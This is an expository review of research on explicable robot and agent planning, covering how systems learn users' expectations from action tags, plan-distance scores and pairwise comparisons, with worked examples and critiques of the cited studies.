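# Learning What Users Expect of an Agent from Their Feedback on Its Behaviour

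## Explicable behaviour and the two models behind it

People who watch a robot, self-driving car or other agent form expectations of what it will do. Researchers in robotics and automated planning call behaviour *explicable* to the degree that it fits those expectations, given that the person already knows the agent's goal. Much of this work comes from Arizona State University. In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) attribute inexplicable behaviour to the observer's partial or inaccurate understanding of the agent, and say that it adds to the observer's mental load and raises doubts about safety around the machine. An agent has no direct access to people's expectations, so it needs a model of them. Its designers can specify that model in advance or fit it to user feedback, such as labels on single actions, scores for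 whole plans, or judgements of which of two behaviours looked more expected.

*Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) introduces the problem with a hypothetical example in which a person watches a drone fly to a destination. In good weather the drone flies almost straight there, as the watcher expects. In a heavy wind that the watcher does not know about, that path may be impossible. The drone could then fly in a smooth curve, which is more efficient because it needs fewer sharp turns, or zigzag roughly along its usual line. Gong and Zhang think the zigzag is likely to look more expected, since it resembles the path the watcher had in mind. The zigzag is neither the drone's best path nor the one the watcher expected, so an agent that could choose only between those two would never find it.

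### The drone as a decision problem

Gong and Zhang write such tasks as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for decisions that follow one another. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the drone's position and speed. An *action* is what the drone can do in it, such as a steering command. The *dynamics* $T(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and wind changes exactly this. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number for how good a step is for the task, and a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and a *trajectory* $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions that results. If $\rho$ gives the probability of each starting state, then a trajectory has probability

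$$p(\tau) = \rho(s_0) \prod_t T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Two people can arrive at very different values for this product. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the drone always steers straight ahead and the watcher believes each such command works 95% of the time. The watcher would then give five straight steps in a row a probability of about 0.77. If the wind lets the command work only 10% of the time, the true probability is 0.00001.

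There are therefore two models. The *agent's model* consists of the true dynamics $T_A$ and the *engineered reward* $r_A$, the task reward written by the designers. The *user's model of the agent* consists of the dynamics $T_H$ that the user believes in and the reward $r_H$ by which the user judges. In Gong and Zhang's formulation, the two models share their states, actions, starting distribution and discount factor, but their dynamics and rewards can differ. The dynamics differ in the drone example and in a navigation task that Gong and Zhang simulate, where the user believes that the agent slips easily on ice and copes well with sand, but it is actually good on ice and gets stuck in sand. The rewards differ when, for example, a car's owner cares more about a smooth ride than its designers did. Both differences can occur together, and the user's expectations follow from the combination.

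The agent starts with only one of these four functions, the engineered reward. It can estimate the true dynamics by acting and recording what happens, but it can't learn the other two this way because they exist only in the user's mind.

*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), a taxonomy of the field, also lists possible mismatches in the user's beliefs about the agent's goals and capabilities, in what the user can observe, and in how much the user can compute. Computation matters because even someone who knew every rule inside a chess program would find many of its moves surprising.

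Much of the older literature describes the same setting in terms of classical planning, where every action has one certain outcome. A *plan*, a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal, replaces the policy, and a cost for each action replaces the reward. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book on this line of research, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) warn that the user's model of the agent only describes what the user expects, and its plans may not work at all, whereas the agent's own model is meant to produce plans that the agent can carry out.

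### Wanting, expecting and guessing the goal

One can ask a user at least three things about an agent: what they want it to do, what they expect it to do, and what they think it is trying to achieve. Only answers about what they expect are evidence about explicability. What a user expects can differ from what they want. For example, a robot that brings coffee unasked may do something its owner wants but did not expect, and a car that brakes hard before every crossing may do what its owner expects even though the owner dislikes it.

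In practice, it can be hard to distinguish what people want from what they expect. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of an agent that refrains from vacuuming while elderly residents sleep. A resident might not want the noise, or might simply not expect anybody to have designed a robot that vacuums at odd hours. They suggest that the distinction may make no difference to the algorithm, since the agent has to weigh its own model against the observer's either way. That seems right for an agent that already has the observer's model, but less convincing for one that must learn the model from people's answers. If people report what they like when asked what they expect, the learned function will predict what they like, and an agent that follows it may keep surprising them. Chakraborti and colleagues recognise this danger, and describe the experimental design in two early studies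 from their own community as noticeably susceptible to it. One of those studies is by Kulkarni, who also co-wrote the taxonomy, and colleagues.

The question about aims belongs to a neighbouring property, and the names are worth keeping apart:

- *Explicability* is how close behaviour comes to what the observer expects, given a known goal.
- *Legibility* is how far behaviour narrows down which goal the agent is pursuing.
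- *Predictability* is how far the behaviour so far narrows down what the agent will do next on the way to a known goal.

Behaviour can be explicable without being predictable, or the reverse. The taxonomy illustrates this with an agent on a grid. When several equally short routes lead to the goal, each is explicable, but the observer cannot yet predict which one the agent will take. Conversely, an agent might start with an odd move that leaves only one way to finish. The rest is then easy to anticipate, but the plan as a whole is still unexpected. In another grid, the agent has an arm that sticks out and could hit a wall. A detour may suit it better than the straight line, but it looks like a bad route to an observer who does not have the arm in mind.

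Some researchers use these words differently. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, define predictability as the match between a trajectory and what an observer expects for a known goal, and measure it as the average log-probability per step under a model of human expectations. That is close to what the Arizona State researchers call explicability, so anyone reading both literatures has to check how each paper defines its terms.

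### Why the agent cannot just do what the user expects

Sreedharan and colleagues consider whether an agent that had the user's model could simply compute the expected behaviour and carry it out. They answer that the model can "at best serve as a guide", because the plans that follow from it may be infeasible or use far too many resources.

In the ice and sand task, the user expects the agent to take the sandy road. In one version, the agent easily gets stuck there, so doing what the user expects means failing the task. In another, the agent can cross the sand, but at a higher cost, and whether it should still do what the user expects is an open question.

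Expected behaviour can also be dangerous. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, point out that the user may not know about some safety constraint. Gong and Zhang found an example with a simulated car that had to react when the car in front slowed abruptly. They told participants that the day was sleety, but 12 of 14 still expected braking to slow the car effectively. When an agent learned only from such people's answers about their expectations, it braked, stayed in its lane and got dangerously close to the car ahead. Gong and Zhang therefore hold that the user's reward should not replace the engineered one, even if the agent could estimate the user's reward perfectly. They keep both and weigh them against each other, with a factor that sets how much explicability counts.

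The agent can also change what the user expects. It can follow its own best plan and tell the user what they need to know to see why the plan makes sense, which the field calls *model reconciliation*. For example, the drone could tell its watcher about the wind. But explanations take time and bandwidth, and Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati mention a robot in a collapsed building and a rover on Mars as agents that may have little bandwidth to spare. If no feasible plan looks explicable, though, communication is the only option left.

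### Where the agent gets the user's model

The simplest way to obtain the human's model is to write it down. Sreedharan and colleagues think this works in households and on factory floors, where there is generally a clear expectation of how to do a task, and designers can build the model from the norms or protocols of the place. In urban search and rescue, the human and robot may start with the same model, but their models diverge as the robot's better sensors give it more information. Other work, such as *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024), assumes that the agent has access to an approximation of the human's model.

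A written-down model can be very small. The one in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) just lists, for each action, the actions that the user expects next. When the robot is about to do something that isn't on the list, it explains the action and adds it. A robot that starts with empty lists therefore explains every action the first time it occurs. An advantage of this method is that the lists can differ between users. But they grow based on what the robot has done, not on anything the user has reported, so the method assumes that seeing an action once, with an explanation, is enough for the user to expect it.

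Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, make a more general assumption. They represent the agent as a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, and give the observer's model of the agent the same network with different probabilities. Because the two models share a structure, designers don't have to align them and can measure how far they diverge at any chosen part. Persiani and Hellström use divergence over goals to measure legibility and divergence over plans to measure predictability. They argue that the approach works even if the observer thinks in quite different terms, because one can always build a larger network that contains both models and set the unused parts to probability zero.

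That reply secures the form of the observer's model. It does not supply the numbers in it, and Persiani and Hellström say themselves that the agent in general cannot know which model the observer is using. Their own test of legible behaviour shows what follows. A simulated agent walked through tunnels with coloured regions, and they increased the weight on legibility from 0 to 5. The legibility score rose from 0.30 to 0.51, while the share of tunnels that the agent finished without hitting an obstacle fell from 0.99 to 0.87. But the observer behind that score was the assumed one, whose candidate explanations were the very policies that the researchers had trained. The cost to the task is real within the simulation, and whether a person would have found the agent any easier to read is unknown. (They did run a study with people on a different use of the model, choosing which planned steps a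 robot should announce, and participants guessed its intention faster than with two simpler orderings.)

An assumption of this kind is more limiting for some tasks than for others. For robot motion, it is often reasonable to assume that people expect short, straight paths, so their expectations don't have to be learned. Tasks with many steps are harder because people's expectations of them vary a great deal. Even for motion, Pagliarani and colleagues call the usual assumption that observer and robot share the same task cost "convenient but restrictive", because an observer does not necessarily rerun the robot's optimiser mentally. They propose estimating expectations from human demonstrations and from the moments when people step in to correct the robot, but they have no results yet. They describe the estimates as proxies that still need to be tested under new conditions and against people's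 own reports.

So where norms are vague or users differ, the agent has to learn from feedback. Gong and Zhang regard recovering both halves of the user's model, the believed dynamics and the reward, as possible but impractical. Every answer depends on both halves, which makes them hard to separate. A user who finds the zigzag more expected than the curve may hold a false belief about the wind, or may just judge flights by how direct they look. Standard methods for inferring a reward from human behaviour avoid the problem by assuming that the person has the dynamics right. Earlier work by the same two researchers showed that when this assumption is false, the method can infer the opposite of what the person prefers. Learning both halves jointly avoids that mistake, but it requires estimating a lot from the limited feedback a user is willing to give.

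A *surrogate model* avoids this problem. It is any learned function that stands in for the user's judgement of how expected a behaviour is. It may label the steps of a plan, predict a score for the whole plan, or give each step a number as a reward function does. The agent can then choose its behaviour without knowing what the user believes about wind or sand. But a surrogate predicts the user's judgement without the reasons for it, so it is of little help to an agent trying to work out what to explain. Its usefulness also depends on whose judgements it was trained on. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues doubt that a model learned from a crowd will be much use with one particular person.

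### What the methods take for granted about the user

Most of this work assumes that the user only observes. The problem is harder when the user is a teammate who acts on what the robot does, and there is evidence that legibility is the more desirable property in that case. Most of the work also assumes that the user knows the goal. Gong and Zhang let the user's reward differ from the designers', as long as the difference does not mislead the user about the agent's goal.

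Gong and Zhang also assume that the user is *noisily rational*, meaning that the user's expectations follow from the user's beliefs and reward, with random errors because people can only compute so much. They concede that this may not describe people perfectly because of cognitive biases, but defend it as common practice. This is a weakness because, unlike random errors, a bias pushes many answers the same way, so collecting more answers will not average it out.

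Finally, they assume that the user's false beliefs do not change easily as the user watches. This is plausible for a deep-seated bias but not for missing information, since somebody who sees the drone struggle for a minute will probably work out that it is windy. Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, drop the assumption and let the user's expectation of the remaining plan change with each action the robot takes, though their formulation fails if the human's and the robot's possible models come from different spaces. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that the need for explicable behaviour may also shrink over longer periods, because people get used to a machine's quirks. An agent that relies on a surrogate trained on first impressions would then be trying to meet expectations its user no longer has.

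## Learning from labels on actions and scores for plans

The earliest surrogate models come from classical planning, where feedback is easy to organise because a user can judge each action in a plan in turn. Researchers at Arizona State built two methods on such judgements. One learns to predict the judgements directly. The other starts from a written-down model of the user and learns how people's judgements depend on the distance between the robot's plan and the plan they expected.

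### Tagging actions with tasks

In *Plan Explainability and Predictability for Cobots*, Zhang, Zhuo and Kambhampati (2015) assume that people understand a robot's behaviour by sorting its actions into tasks, so that a string of arm movements becomes "picking up the cup", and that an action makes no sense to a person who can't connect it with any task. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2017), Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues renamed explainability "explicability" and added a study with a physical robot. Sreedharan and colleagues credit the 2017 paper with introducing explicability.

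To collect feedback, the designers first list the tasks that matter in the domain. A user then watches a plan unfold one action at a time, without seeing what comes next, and tags each action with the task or tasks it seems to serve. If the user can't think of any, the action gets no tag. The explicability score is the share of actions that have one:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{number of actions with at least one tag}}{\text{number of actions in the plan}}.$$

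Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a rover on a small grid. The user knows that the rover has to put a box into a storage area and observe two marked places. The available tags are *collect*, *store* and *observe*. The rover drives from location 5 to location 4, where a box lies, and loads the box. The user tags both actions *collect*. The storage area is close by, so the user expects the rover to go there next, but it drives to location 1 instead. One of the places to observe is location 0, so the user can still tag this move *observe*. Then the rover drives straight back to location 4. The user sees no reason for this and gives it no tag. Three of the first four actions have a tag, so the score at this point is 3/4.

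The score $\theta$ measures whether people can make sense of an action, which is less demanding than explicability as fit with expectations. When the rover moved to location 1, the user had expected it to store, but the move counts in full because the user found a purpose for it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues capture the surprise in a separate *predictability* score. For each action, the user names the current task and the task they expect next, and the score is the share of actions for which the guess about the next task is right. The guesses for the two *collect* actions were wrong, because the user expected *store* and the rover went off to observe.

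Since $\theta$ is a share, a robot could also raise it by padding the plan. If the rover added four harmless actions that the user would tag, its score would rise from 3/4 to 7/8 even though the odd move was still in the plan. Zhang and colleagues concede that the formula seems to allow this but think it unlikely, since tags depend on context and users would rarely tag a redundant action. This is a fair answer for real users but a weaker one for a learned model of them, because a planner that searches for high scores will also find plans in which the model tags more actions than people would.

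### Learning to predict the tags

Users can't tag every plan that a robot might consider, so Zhang and colleagues train a *conditional random field* to do it. This is a statistical model for labelling the items of a sequence when neighbouring labels depend on each other. Let $x_i$ be the available information about action $i$ and $y_i$ its tag. In the simplest version, the linear chain that they use, the probability of a whole sequence of tags is

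$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \prod_i \Phi(y_{i-1}, y_i, x_i).$$

Each factor $\Phi$ is a positive number that is larger when the tag better fits the action and the tag before it. $Z(x)$ is the sum of the products of these factors over all possible taggings, which makes the probabilities add up to one. For example, if the first three tags were fixed and the factors for the fourth action were 3 for no tag and 1 for each of the three tasks, the model would give "no tag" a probability of 3/6. Training adjusts the factors to make the taggings users gave as probable as possible. To score a new plan, the robot finds its most probable tagging and counts the tags.

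Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of information that could go into $x_i$:

- *Plan features* are the name of the action and the state after it, for example that the rover has just driven and is now at location 4, where a box lies.
- *Motion features* describe how the robot carries out the action. A robot crossing a river may look as if it is swimming or pedalling, depending on how it moves.
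- *Interaction features* describe the person, such as how far away they are and what they are doing. These come mostly from sensors, which is awkward, because a robot that is still choosing a plan has no sensor readings from it and has to estimate them.

The experiments used plan features alone, so it is unknown how much the other two would help.

With a trained model, the robot can tag a set of reasonably efficient candidate plans and pick the one with the best score. It can also use the score while it plans. To do this, Zhang and colleagues modified FastForward, a planner that builds a plan action by action. FastForward estimates how far each state is from the goal by solving an easier version of the task in which actions never undo anything. The modified version appends this easier solution to the actions chosen so far, tags the whole sequence, and combines the resulting score with the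 distance estimate.

### Tests with a simulated rover and a real robot

In the simulated tests, Zhang and colleagues used a rule instead of a user to tag a rover's actions. The rover moved on a 4×4 grid and had some hidden places to visit, which made its route look erratic to anyone who knew only its public goal. The rule left an action untagged if it brought the rover no closer to finishing the public goal, and otherwise chose a tag mainly by the nearest target. They trained the model on 1,000 plans with up to three hidden places and tested it on 100 new ones. The score from the model's tags was generally between 50% and 150% of the score from the rule's tags.

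They take this as a sign that the approach works, but the fit is loose. At those limits, a plan with a true score of 0.6 could be scored anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. In the 2015 paper, going from 1,000 to 1,900 training plans barely helped. The researchers took this as evidence that the method needs relatively little data, but it could just as well mean that a linear chain with these features could not do any better.

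A loose fit may still be good enough for ranking plans. Zhang and colleagues generated 20 candidate plans for each of 50 public goals and chose the one with the highest predicted score. According to the rule's own tags, the chosen plans were significantly more explicable than randomly chosen ones, except when the rover had at most one hidden place to visit. The modified planner also did better than the ordinary one, but they compared the two only on tasks where the ordinary plan had a predicted score below 0.85, which left room for improvement. When they steered the planner by the predictability score, the average plan grew from about 23.1 to 24.6 steps. Their table puts the increase at 6.5%, although they report it as about 10%.

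In the study with people, a physical robot built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift, but observers could not tell them from the light ones, so the plan that took the robot the least effort could look needlessly long. The training set consisted of 23 plans for three-block towers. The researchers turned these into about 15,000 training examples by swapping the names of the blocks, which added no new human judgements.

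Thirteen people then watched videos of two plans for each of eight new tasks, one from a planner that only minimised cost and one from the modified planner. They tagged every action and rated how comprehensible each plan was from 1 to 10. They found a purpose for 97.3% of the actions in the modified planner's plans, which they rated 9.65 on average, and for 77.8% of the actions in the cost-minimising planner's plans, which they rated 6.92. Both differences were significant (p < 0.001). The ratings agreed reasonably well with the tags. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.78 for the modified planner's plans and 0.67 for the others.

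These are large differences, and the new towers had up to five blocks, so the model worked on taller towers than it had seen in training. But the researchers only made test tasks in which plans were likely to look odd, so the gap on ordinary tasks is probably smaller. They also used just one tag, *building tower*, which made tagging a yes-or-no question, so the study provides little evidence about whether people sort a robot's actions into several tasks. They do not report how often the model's tags matched the participants' tags, which would have been the most direct test of the surrogate.

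### When the user is a teammate

*Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Sonawane and colleagues, 2018) extended tagging to plans that contain the person's actions as well as the robot's. In a simulated disaster site, the person has a floor plan from before the disaster and tells a remote robot which marked place to visit next. The robot always obeys, but it may take a strange route because it can sense blocked paths that aren't on the floor plan.

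To plan for both itself and the person, the robot needs a rough model that predicts the person's commands. If the person gives a different command from the one predicted, the robot makes a new plan. The conditional random field receives the actions so far as the beginning of that plan, so it can tag later actions in context. Feedback is simpler than in the rover example. After each robot action, the program asks whether that action made sense.

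Zakershahrak and colleagues trained the model on 34 recorded runs, again multiplied by renaming, and tested it on four problems. The share of explicable actions was 0.820 for their planner and 0.672 for ordinary FastForward. They also had people work with a robot that ran the ordinary planner. They expected the resulting joint plans to be fairly explicable because people adapt when the robot surprises them, and these plans scored 0.811. They conclude that their planner comes closer to what people expect.

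This evidence is thin. The new planner did better on two of the four problems and tied on the other two. Every human action counted as explicable, so a plan scores higher just by having the person give more commands. Nobody worked with the new planner, and Zakershahrak and colleagues leave it to future studies with people to test whether it reduces replanning for the robot or mental load for the human.

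### Learning how distance becomes a verdict

*Explicable Robot Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2016) instead assumes that the robot already has the user's model of it, written as a planning model with its own actions, preconditions, effects and costs. The user expects the plans with the lowest cost under that model. The robot learns from feedback how much a given departure from those plans bothers the user.

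They describe a departure by three distances from the earlier literature on plans. Each runs from 0 for no difference to 1.

- *Action distance* is the share of distinct actions that the two plans do not have in common. Plans with the actions {a, b, c, d} and {a, b, e} share two of five, so their distance is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The order of the actions makes no difference.
- *Causal link distance* applies the same formula to causal links. A causal link consists of an action, a fact that the action brings about, and the next action, which needs that fact. Unlocking a door and then opening it is one such link.
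- *State sequence distance* compares the plans moment by moment. If the longer plan passes through $n$ states and the shorter through $n'$, it is

$$\delta_S = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{n'} \Delta(s_k, s'_k) + (n - n')\right],$$

where $\Delta$ is the share of facts on which the two states at step $k$ differ. States without a counterpart count as completely different.

In an example from Kulkarni and colleagues, a robot crosses a grid from (1,1) to (5,4). The user expects four moves, by way of (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4). Some cells have glass floors, which the robot can cross only with special sensors at extra cost, so it takes six moves, by way of (2,2), (2,3), (2,4), (3,5) and (4,4). The plans share three of seven distinct moves, so the action distance is 4/7. They share one of seven causal links, the arrival at (4,4) that makes the last move possible, so the causal link distance is 6/7.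 Of the five intermediate positions on the robot's route, only the first matches, so the state sequence distance is 4/5. Both plans pass through (4,4), but at different times, so this shared position does not reduce the state sequence distance. By the same measure, a robot that followed the expected route exactly but one step late would also be rated very different.

Several plans may be optimal under the user's model, in which case the robot measures how far its own plan is from the closest one. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the closest plan is only a stand-in, because nobody knows which plan the user is comparing against. Any function learned from these distances is therefore an approximation.

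### The car study

To learn that function, Kulkarni and colleagues generated 40 plans for a simulated self-driving car, some of which included bad driving manners such as overtaking on the wrong side or changing lanes without signalling. Twenty people with driving experience each judged eight plans, which gave 160 scored plans. They marked each action 1 if it was explicable and 0 if not, and the plan's score was the average of these marks.

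The same people answered a questionnaire about how they assumed the car worked, and the researchers wrote the user's model from their answers. The researchers also had to define by hand which actions in the car's model corresponded to which actions in the user's. The finished model agreed with about 72.3% of the participants' marks. Kulkarni and colleagues call this a good approximation, but the model got more than a quarter of the marks wrong even though it was based on the same participants' answers.

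A linear formula predicted the scores badly. Its accuracy, as they report it, was 7% with causal link distance alone, 10% with action distance, 27% with state sequence distance and 28% with all three. The formula with all three was

$$\text{score} = 0.93 + 0.207\,\delta_A - 0.061\,\delta_C - 0.626\,\delta_S.$$

For a plan with the distances from the grid example, this gives a score of about 0.50. Oddly, a larger action distance slightly raises the score, so the weights are hard to interpret individually.

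They then tried a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can fit nonlinear relationships. It accounted for 87% of the variation in the scores ($R^2 = 0.87$). But they present this as a measure of fit and do not say that they held any plans back for testing. With only 40 different plans and such a flexible model, some of the increase from 28% to 87% could be memorisation.

### Searching with a score that can fall

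Planners usually rely on the fact that cost only goes up as a plan gets longer, so they can drop a partial plan once it costs more than the best complete plan found so far. An explicability score, however, can fall and then rise. Suppose a car moves into the left lane in three small steps, all of which make sense, and then switches on its left indicator. The score drops from 1 to 3/4, then rises to 4/5 if the next action makes sense. So a partial plan with a low score may still end up as the best one, and the first complete plan the search finds may not be the most explicable.

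Kulkarni and colleagues deal with this through *reconciliation search*. At each step, the search extends the partial plan with the highest predicted score. To predict that score, it compares the robot's actions so far with a plan that leads to the same state in the user's model. It drops partial plans only when they exceed a cost limit. When it reaches the goal, it stores the plan and continues until it has tried the loop-free plans within the limit, then returns the one with the best score. Stopping the search early gives the best plan found so far. The drawback is that a great many plans may fall within the limit, especially for long tasks.

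On 13 new driving tasks, the search always found a plan with a higher explicability score than the lowest-cost plan. In six of them, the more explicable plan cost no more. But in the 2016 version, the scores in this comparison appear to be predictions from the learned function, which is what the search maximises. If so, the result shows that the search works, but not that people would find its plans more explicable.

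A later version adds a robot that delivers drinks and electronic devices on a tray. In the most efficient plan, the robot carries both at once, while in the explicable plan it makes separate trips in case a drink spills. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the explicable plans were always less efficient in this domain, and that people scored them higher than the most efficient plans. They report that people also preferred explicable plans in the car domain.

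A low mark is hard to interpret in either setting. Someone who objects to overtaking on the wrong side, or to a drink next to a phone, may be surprised or may just disapprove. Chakraborti and colleagues warned about this confusion between what users expect and what they want.

### Choosing between tagging and distances

The choice between the two methods depends mostly on whether a good model of the user already exists. If it doesn't, only tagging will work. Sreedharan and colleagues stress that tagging requires only a labelling function, not a full planning model of the user's beliefs, and they suggest that recurrent neural networks or transformers could replace the conditional random field. But the designers must supply a list of tasks, and the model has to learn everything about the user's expectations from examples. Tagging also gives the robot no expected plan to compare with its own.

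If a good model of the user is available, for example in a factory with fixed procedures, the distance method has much less to learn, since its function takes only three numbers as input. The robot can work out the expected plan for every new task and find where its own plan differs. However, feedback can't correct a mistake in that model. If the model predicts that the user expects the left-hand corridor when they actually expect the right-hand one, the right-hand route will be measured as far from the expected plan, however many users approve of it. The regression receives only the distances, so it can't learn that the model predicted the wrong corridor.

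Both methods require a lot of work from users. A plan with 20 steps takes 20 judgements, or 40 if the user also names the task they expect next. At that length, the 1,000 training plans for the simulated rover would have taken 20,000 judgements from real people. The block-building robot needed only 23 plans, but its domain was tiny and had a single tag. The car study divided the work among 20 people and fitted one function to all of them, so it is unclear how well that function describes any one driver.

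Both methods also assume that actions and states are discrete and that each action's outcome is certain. Neither assumption holds for the drone in the wind. The same steering commands can produce many different flights, so there is no single sequence of states to tag or compare before takeoff. The drone's position and speed are also continuous, so two flights a centimetre apart might never share an exact state, and state sequence distance would treat them as completely different unless somebody first divided the air into cells. In Gong and Zhang's later method for such tasks, users choose which of two behaviours they find more expected, and the method learns a reward for each step from their choices.

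## Learning a surrogate reward from comparisons

Gong and Zhang's comparison-based method, Explicable Policy Search, needs neither a list of tasks nor a written-down model of the user. It learns a reward for each step, which is the right thing to learn given how they define explicability.

### Comparing what happens with what the user expects

In the supplement to their paper, Gong and Zhang describe a useful test case, the ice-and-sand task. The agent starts in the upper left corner of a 7×7 map and has to reach a goal in the lower right. An icy road runs along the top to a pit at the far end, a sandy road runs down the left side, and the area between them is impassable. The agent gains 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for entering the pit, and loses 1 for each step. It also gets some reward for every move towards the goal.

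To get numbers that can be checked by hand, suppose the agent only chooses a road and then either arrives or fails. The user expects it to take the sand with probability 0.8 and the ice with probability 0.2, and believes that sand works 90% of the time and ice 60%. (These figures are invented.) The user's expectations then look like this:

| Outcome | Probability for the user | Natural logarithm |
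|---|---|---|
| Sand, arrives | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | −0.33 |
| Sand, gets stuck | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | −2.53 |
| Ice, arrives | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | −2.12 |
| Ice, slips | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | −2.53 |

The agent's real behaviour gives the same four outcomes other probabilities. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far apart two such distributions are. If $p_A(\tau)$ is the probability that the agent produces trajectory $\tau$, and $p_H(\tau)$ is the probability that the user gives it, then

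$$D_{KL}(p_A \,\|\, p_H) = \sum_\tau p_A(\tau) \log \frac{p_A(\tau)}{p_H(\tau)}.$$

The KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Gong and Zhang's explicability score is the negative of this divergence, so the best possible score is 0.

They first considered a simpler measure, the average of $p_H(\tau)$ over the trajectories that the agent produces. They rejected it because it ignores how often the agent produces each one. In their view, the agent should produce each trajectory with the probability the user gives it, and producing it more or less often should lower the score. Suppose that both roads work as the user believes. An agent that always takes the sand averages 0.66 on the simpler measure, and one that takes it 80% of the time averages 0.55. The KL score reverses the order, with −0.22 for the first agent and 0 for the second.

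I'm not sure users would agree with this ranking, because it depends on what the 0.8 means. If the user thinks the agent varies its route, an agent that never touches the ice is a little odd. But the user may instead think the agent always takes the same road, and be 80% sure it is the sandy one. An agent that always takes the sand then does what the user thought most likely, yet the KL score still penalises it.

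The two kinds of mismatch also get very different scores. Leaving out the ice gives a divergence of 0.22, but always taking it would give 1.61, because the divergence averages over what the agent actually does. If the agent did something that the user had ruled out completely, the divergence would be infinite.

In the real task the roads don't work as the user believes. Suppose sand works only 20% of the time and ice 95%. An agent that copies the user's expected choices exactly, taking the sand 80% of the time, scores −1.16, because it keeps getting stuck and the user hardly expects that. The best available score is −1.06, which the agent gets by taking the sand only 59% of the time. Gong and Zhang note more generally that the score gives the agent a reason to avoid places where either its dynamics or its choices differ from what the user believes.

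### One function in place of two

Both distributions are products over the steps of a trajectory, so the logarithm turns them into sums. The starting probabilities are the same in both models and cancel, which leaves

$$-D_{KL} = -\mathbb{E}_{p_A}\Big[\sum_t \log T_A + \log \pi_A - \log T_H - \log \pi_H\Big].$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the agent's policy and $\pi_H$ is the policy that the user expects. The agent has no access to the believed dynamics $T_H$ or the expected policy $\pi_H$, but these two terms only ever appear added together. It therefore needs their sum and nothing else about them:

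$$u_H = \log T_H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) + \log \pi_H(a_t \mid s_t).$$

This is the surrogate reward. In the example, its values are the logarithms in the last column of the table. "Sand, arrives" gets −0.33 whether the user is 80% sure of the road and 90% sure that it works, or the other way round.

Gong and Zhang reach the same function from the other direction. They look for a reward that makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its total reward,

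$$p_H(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_t u_H(s_t, a_t)\Big),$$

and setting $u_H$ to the sum of the two logarithms does this. They also claim that no other function would, although in practice they just normalise the rewards they learn.

In the derivation, the believed dynamics depend on the next state $s_{t+1}$, but the program's learned function receives only the current state and action. So it can't give "take the sandy road" one value when the agent arrives and another when it gets stuck. In a longer trajectory, it can partly compensate at the next step, when the agent's position shows what happened.

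An agent could also learn the user's beliefs and reward separately. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) presents an algorithm that infers people's beliefs about the dynamics from their behaviour, then uses those beliefs to infer their reward. In simulation, it recovered accurate rewards from misguided demonstrations, whereas a method that assumed the person's beliefs were correct did not. However, learning the two separately does not help an agent improve its KL score.

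Learning a whole probability distribution from comparisons is still difficult. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), which tackles the related problem of recovering a person's beliefs as a probability density, describes the problem as still elusive after two decades of work on preference data.

### From answers to rewards

Users can't report $u_H$, but they can compare two *segments*, short pieces cut from the agent's trajectories. To connect the answers with $u_H$, Gong and Zhang use the *softmax choice rule*. It gives the probability that the user calls segment $\sigma_1$ more expected than segment $\sigma_2$:

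$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t u_H(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t u_H(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t u_H(s^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

Since $u_H$ is a logarithm, the exponentials turn it back into probabilities. The user should choose "sand, arrives" over "ice, arrives" with probability 0.72/(0.72 + 0.12) = 0.86. Comparing the two outcomes on the same road shows how reliable the user thinks that road is. The user should choose "sand, arrives" over "sand, gets stuck" with probability 0.9, which is how often the user thinks sand works. The user should choose "ice, arrives" over "sand, gets stuck" with probability 0.6, so this user would find success on the unexpected road slightly less surprising than failure on the expected one.

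The rule comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), where it was used to model what people prefer. It adapts the much older Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

To fit the function, the program adjusts $u_H$ to make the *cross-entropy loss* as small as possible:

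$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1)\big].$$

The sum runs over all the answers collected. If the user chose the first segment, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0. With the values in the table, choosing "sand, arrives" over "ice, arrives" adds 0.15 to the loss, and the opposite choice adds 1.95. Answers with a low predicted probability therefore influence the fit most.

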